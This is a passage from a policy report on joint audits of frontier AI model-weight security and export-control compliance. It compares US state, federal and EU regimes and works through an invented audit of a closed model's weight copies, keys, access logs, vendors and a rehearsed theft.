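The Justice Department's data security rule, 28 CFR Part 202, comes closest to a joint audit, although it protects a different kind of data. It restricts deals that could give China, Russia and certain other countries access to government-related data or large amounts of Americans' sensitive personal data. A US company can still make some of these deals, such as hiring a vendor, if it follows CISA's security requirements.

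A company must have an independent audit for each calendar year in which it makes such a deal, according to the copy of the rule on CustomsMobile, a customs website. The auditor examines the security measures and the company's records of who the other party is, including an organisation's ownership or a person's citizenship or main residence. The auditor cannot be a "covered person", broadly someone with close ties to one of the restricted countries. The report must describe any failure of the security measures, and the company must keep it for ten years. The record-keeping section, as copied on CustomsMobile, also requires the company to keep the results of audits of its compliance with any licence conditions.

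The audit provisions do not mention model weights, but the rule could still affect a developer that lets a labelling firm in China read health conversations from more than 10,000 Americans to prepare training data. The auditor would examine the firm's access to those conversations but would have no reason to examine the model trained on them.

### The EU code and the state laws

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers weights in more detail. It gives providers of the largest models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it, xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has declined. A signatory states which attackers its security should stop, including insiders. It keeps a register of where its unreleased weights are stored, encrypts the weights and restricts the interfaces that can access them. A model is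 exempt if it is weaker than one that anyone can download, and ECCN 4E091 has a similar exemption.

Signatories to the code send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, along with any available reports from outside security auditors. The code sets no yearly schedule for security audits and does not test compliance with export licences.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to have a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure "unreleased model weights". Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as violating such a framework. Only the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties under the law, according to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm. Neither SB 53 nor New York's similar law requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

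California legislators also considered two bills on AI auditors. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with the state, and SB 813 would let the state approve private bodies to certify developers that applied. Neither bill in that form would require developers to commission audits of their model weights.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The House had passed it 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. From 1 January 2028, a developer needs a yearly independent audit if it has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's framework requirements, which include following its own published framework.

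The Illinois framework must cover the security of unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The Act does not define "unreleased", but the sensible reading includes the weights of a closed model that customers already use, because the developer has released access to the model but not the weights. On a narrower reading, the duty would end when the model went on sale, even though the weights would still be worth stealing.

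The Act does not require the auditor to look at export licences. A developer could bring them into the audit by writing export checks into its own framework, which the auditor would then have to test. The developer has little reason to do so, since each broken commitment could lead to a fine and appear in a public report.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on controls and audits. Each company agreed to monitor its models, assign an internal team to check the controls, work with an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or choose a testing method. The companies will meet to set standards themselves.

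The passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) mention neither model weights nor export law. They mention hacking only by models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", so an auditor could follow those terms without checking whether a spy could copy the model.

| Regime | Standard | Who appoints the auditor | Frequency | Who sees the report | Maximum penalty |
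|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS compliance guidelines | The EAR and the company's own procedures | The company | Regular, but voluntary | The company | None for not auditing |
| BIS end-use checks | The EAR and any licence terms | BIS sends its own officers | When BIS chooses | BIS | $374,474 or twice the transaction's value per civil violation of the EAR |
| Justice Department data rule | CISA's requirements and the rule itself | The company | Yearly, if it makes restricted deals | The company; the department can examine it | Civil penalties; prison for wilful violations |
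| EU code of practice | The provider's security goal, within the code's terms | The company | No fixed schedule for security audits | The company and the AI Office | Under the AI Act, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | The developer's own framework | No audit required | – | – | $1 million per violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | The Act and the developer's own framework | The company | Yearly from 2028 | The company; the state and the public get a redacted copy | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
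| White House accord | Each company's own controls | The company | Not specified | A committee of the board | None |

The table omits the audit that defence contractors would have faced under CMMC because that audit concerns controlled government information, and a commercial model's weights do not fall into that category.

### One weight file in a joint audit

An invented example shows how auditors could use the same evidence to check both security and export compliance. A developer in Oregon has a closed model with two terabytes of weights. It runs one copy on a cluster in Norway rented from a US cloud company, and an outside contractor maintains the machines there. BIS has sent the developer a letter requiring a licence to export the weights or release them to any foreign person. The developer has a licence covering the Norwegian site and seven named foreign engineers.

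| Step | Evidence | Security question | Export question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory and classification | Register of copies, search of storage, training records, letters from BIS | Does the developer know where every copy is? | Which rules apply, and does the licence cover every copy? |
| Access | Access lists and personnel records | Does each person need access? | Who is a foreign person, and does the licence name them? |
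| Keys | Key server records and a supervised attempt to take a key | Can one person obtain a key alone? | Can anyone unlock the weights who may not lawfully see them? |
| Output rates | Network settings and a trial transfer | Would anyone stop a large transfer in time? | Which countries has the file gone to? |
| Logs | The full access log and some planted entries | Is the log complete? | Who actually opened the weights? |
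| Vendors | Contracts, staff lists and ownership records | Can a vendor's employee reach the weights? | Who owns the vendor, and what is its employees' status? |
| Rehearsed theft | A timeline and a record of decisions | How much of the file got out? | Whom must the developer tell, and when? |

#### Finding and classifying the copies

The developer's register lists six copies. The auditor searches the storage systems herself and finds a seventh, which a researcher had compressed to half a terabyte for a test. She finds it by looking for large files and for accounts that had read the original. Searching for the original's hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, would have missed the copy because compression changes the contents. The compressed copy would be nearly as useful to a thief as the original and much quicker to steal.

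The auditor then asks the legal department for every letter it has received from BIS, since she may not find them anywhere else. Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* notes that nothing about Commerce's June order to Anthropic appeared in the Federal Register. In its letter to this developer, BIS names the model but doesn't say whether the letter covers compressed versions, so she advises the developer to assume it does. She also checks the training records, because a collection of missile drawings in the training data could bring the model under the ITAR.

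#### Who can reach the file

Sixty accounts can read the weights, and 50 of them belong to people. Of those people, 41 are citizens, permanent residents or protected refugees, and the export licence names seven of the other nine. The logs show that one of the remaining two never opened the file, so the developer probably did not release the weights to him. The last engineer opened it on 14 days, so the developer has probably violated the EAR.

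The security findings concern different people from the licence problem, which involves two engineers who both need the weights for their work. Twenty-three other employees, most of them US citizens, have not used their access for six months. Their unused accounts raise no export issue, but each one gives an attacker another password to steal.

The other ten accounts belong to programs, which have no citizenship, so the auditor finds out who can give each program instructions. One program is an AI agent that any of the developer's 300 researchers can ask to run an experiment on the model. If the agent will also copy files on request, the number of people who can reach the weights is closer to 300 than 50, and the developer has not checked the export status of most of them.

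#### Keys and transfers

The developer keeps its keys on a server in Oregon. Under the auditor's supervision, an administrator tries to take one without a colleague's approval and fails. But the auditor then finds a spare key in the cloud company's key store in Norway. An engineer had put it there in case the connection to Oregon failed. The cloud company's staff could use the key to decrypt the weights, which the licence does not authorise them to see.

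The link between Oregon and Norway carries ten gigabits a second, enough to move the full file in about 27 minutes and the compressed copy in less than seven. A speed cap low enough to be safe would make the link useless, so the developer allows connections only between two approved addresses. The auditor tries to send a file of random data to a third address, and the system blocks the transfer.

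The transfer records also show that the cloud company moved an encrypted backup to Sweden for a weekend while it repaired the Norwegian site. The licence covers only Norway. The EAR's encryption provision might have covered the move, but probably not while the cloud company held the spare key. One engineer's shortcut therefore weakened both the developer's security and its legal position.

#### Logs

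Auditors usually examine a sample of records, but a sample is likely to miss rare events. If two of the 10,000 entries in a file's access log show unlicensed access, a random sample of 200 has about a 4 per cent chance of including at least one of them. An auditor can instead use a computer to compare every entry with personnel records. She can also open the file several times, note when she did so, and check that each access appears in the log.

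The developer deletes its access logs after a year, which its security team considers long enough to investigate an intrusion. The EAR generally require exporters to keep records of their transactions for five years. The auditor recommends keeping a smaller record for the full five years, showing who opened the weights and when.

#### Vendors

A developer can audit a cloud company's site only if their contract allows it. Under a contract that does, the auditor asks for records of the cloud company's checks on its other customers, which BIS already expects the company's chip suppliers to obtain. These records may reveal a hostile customer at the same site, and they show whether the cloud company risks breaking BIS's limits on renting out chips. WilmerHale notes that those limits contain no exception for data centres that US companies operate.

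The maintenance contractor can replace staff without notice, and it has sent a Russian citizen who lives in Norway on a temporary permit. He can enter the server room and connect a keyboard to a machine that holds readable weights. If he saw the weights, that could count as a re-export to Russia. The developer gives him supervised access to the cooling and power equipment, which is all his job requires, and stops all maintenance workers from connecting to the servers.

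#### The rehearsed theft

Finally, a team of testers poses as a state actor. The developer gives them a stolen contractor password and puts a half-terabyte dummy file in place of the compressed weights. The testers start copying the file out at 50 megabits a second, which would take about 22 hours to finish. An analyst notices after nine hours, but staff need another two to find someone with the authority to cut the connection, and by then the testers have half the file.

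After the test, the security team says it would have preferred to watch a real intruder for another day to learn who he was. The company's lawyer objects that a developer that knowingly let the copying continue might no longer count as an "unwitting" victim under the EAR. They agree that the team can keep watching an intruder only after cutting off his route to the weights.

The staff then decide whom they would have told if the theft had been real:

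| Recipient | Duty to report the theft of weights |
|---|---|
| BIS | No general duty under the EAR, but a licence or letter may contain one |
| State Department | Possibly, if the model contains ITAR technical data and the thief is from an embargoed country such as China |
| Illinois | Within 72 hours, but only if the theft results in death or injury |
| California | Within 15 days, on the same condition |
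| EU AI Office | Within five days, if the developer has signed the code |
| Investors | Within four business days of deciding that the theft is material, if the company is listed in the United States |

An intelligence service that copies a model and uses it quietly may not injure anyone for years, if ever. No one would then have to report the theft to either state, though this is the kind of theft that this report is mainly about. The EU code is the better template because its reporting duty depends on the loss of the weights, not on what the thief does with them.

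#### One investigation, two reports

The developer should get two reports from this audit, one on security and one on export compliance. The export findings are close to admissions of unlawful conduct, so companies often have their lawyers commission such work to keep it confidential. Illinois law, however, requires a developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of its audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

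The Act allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A finding that an engineer not covered by an export licence accessed the weights 14 times does not clearly fit any of these categories. Developers would therefore resist adding export questions to the audit if all the findings had to go in one report. The auditor can instead collect the evidence once, write a security report for the state, and give the export findings to the developer's lawyers, who can decide whether to disclose them to BIS.

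### Testing whether a state could get in

The hypothetical audit found a spare key and an unlicensed engineer, both of which a diligent person can find by reading records. An attestation that a developer's controls work does not show that they would stop an intelligence service. The security levels reported for OpenAI and Anthropic are well below those meant to stop one.

A developer learns more from adversarial testing, because testers look for any way in, whether or not a standard mentions it. The Bank of England's CBEST scheme is one model. Specialists study the attackers most likely to target a particular bank, then imitate them against its live systems. At an AI developer, testers could try to recruit a volunteer on the staff, enter the building or plant a device in a shipment of servers.

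Failed attacks are weaker evidence of security than they seem. A team with a 45 per cent chance of success on each attempt would still fail five times in a row about once in 20 tries, so after five failures the sixth attempt could still have a fairly high chance of working. A leading intelligence service also has more time, money and secret knowledge than a hired team. A successful attack is much more informative, because it proves that a route exists.

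Examiners with government security clearances could test a developer's defences against methods that foreign intelligence services are using now, but they might be able to explain some findings only to employees who also had clearances.

### Audit files as targets

A thief who obtained the joint audit's working papers would learn where all seven copies are, which account can access them and how long the analysts take to react. The papers are also small enough to get past limits on outgoing data.

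Illinois lets a developer require auditors to work on its premises and bar them from copying or removing material, or even taking notes. But the developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as a model is on the market, plus five years. The Justice Department's ten-year rule also requires a document that lists security failures to be kept. A developer could reduce the danger these records pose by keeping them on a computer with no network connection and fixing each fault before storing the final version.

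The auditor's staff need checks too. An auditor who shows controlled chip designs to a foreign colleague may cause a release herself. The Justice Department's rule excludes covered persons as auditors, but the Illinois Act sets no such condition. It requires the report to list the people involved, which helps an investigator afterwards but does not prevent the release.

If strict secrecy rules stop an auditor from taking notes, she will struggle to defend her conclusions, and another expert cannot check them. Illinois officials may not see the full report either, because the Act lets them request it but allows redactions. Letting a few cleared officials read the complete text at the developer's site would be safer than sending it to a state office, and would still let someone outside the company question it.

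### Nationality and discrimination law

An auditor looking for foreign persons can lead a developer to break anti-discrimination law. US immigration law generally forbids employers to discriminate by citizenship status in hiring or dismissing citizens, refugees and many permanent residents. A separate civil rights law forbids discrimination by national origin. Export law does not justify refusing to employ permanent residents or refugees, because it does not count them as foreign persons.

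In April 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a Justice Department claim that the company had combined its export checks with its checks on the right to work, and had unnecessarily required permanent residents to show a foreign passport.

An AI developer would be making a mistake if it responded to a warning about Chinese espionage by denying everyone born in China access to its model weights. Some of those people would be US citizens, for whom the developer needs no export licence, and the policy would miss an American recruited by a foreign intelligence service.

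A developer can avoid most of this by handling right-to-work checks, export status and security separately. It checks a person's right to work in the usual way. It asks about export status only when a job involves controlled data, and it asks everyone in that job the same questions. Security staff look at conduct and outside ties, such as an undisclosed start-up, under rules that apply to every employee. If a foreign engineer needs a licence, the company can apply for one or give her other work until it arrives, but it should take legal advice before rejecting her for the job.

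### Who chooses and pays the auditor

During debate on Illinois's SB 315, Senate Republican leader John Curran said he saw nothing to stop his "next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor", according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. Later amendments addressed much of this concern. The auditor must now have experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of advanced models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. TechNet, an industry group, still had concerns about the judgements private auditors would have to make.

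The developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year. Only a few companies are large enough to need these audits, so losing one client could cost a specialist firm much of its income. An auditor in that position might describe a serious weakness as an "area for improvement" without meaning to mislead anyone.

Economists tested a way to make pollution audits more accurate in Gujarat, India. They randomly assigned auditors to one group of factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported far more accurately than those whom other factories chose and paid themselves, and the factories under the new system reduced their pollution. A state or federal agency could do the same for AI developers by collecting a fee from each and assigning auditors from an approved list. The list might be short at first,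 because Illinois has allowed only about 18 months between the signing of the law and the first audits.

Employees are another check on an auditor who is too deferential to the developer. Under the Illinois Act, staff who deal with serious safety incidents can report violations to the state, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. A security engineer outside that group may still be protected by the state's general whistleblower law.

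Resident examiners would go further. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, and federal bank supervisors keep teams of examiners at the largest banks. An examiner based at an AI developer could look at a new contractor or an unusual transfer within a week, while there was still time to act, whereas a yearly auditor might not see it until 11 months later. The same examiner could also check the access log for both security and export compliance.

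Examiners who spend years at one company may come to see problems as its managers do, which is a reason to rotate them. Examiners would also be new insiders whom a foreign intelligence service could try to recruit, but they do not need to be able to copy the weights. Read-only access to logs, key records and licences would be enough for most of their work, and the developer could open anything more sensitive in their presence.

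Giving one examiner authority over both security and export compliance would probably require a new federal law, because BIS's licence conditions do not apply to weights that never leave the United States. Illinois's Act already lets the state accept compliance with federal rules instead of its own, if the federal rules are at least as strict and include independent audits. The signatories of the White House accord also agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress does so, it could have auditors check weight security and export status as well at little extra cost, because both checks depend largely on records that a careful developer already keeps.
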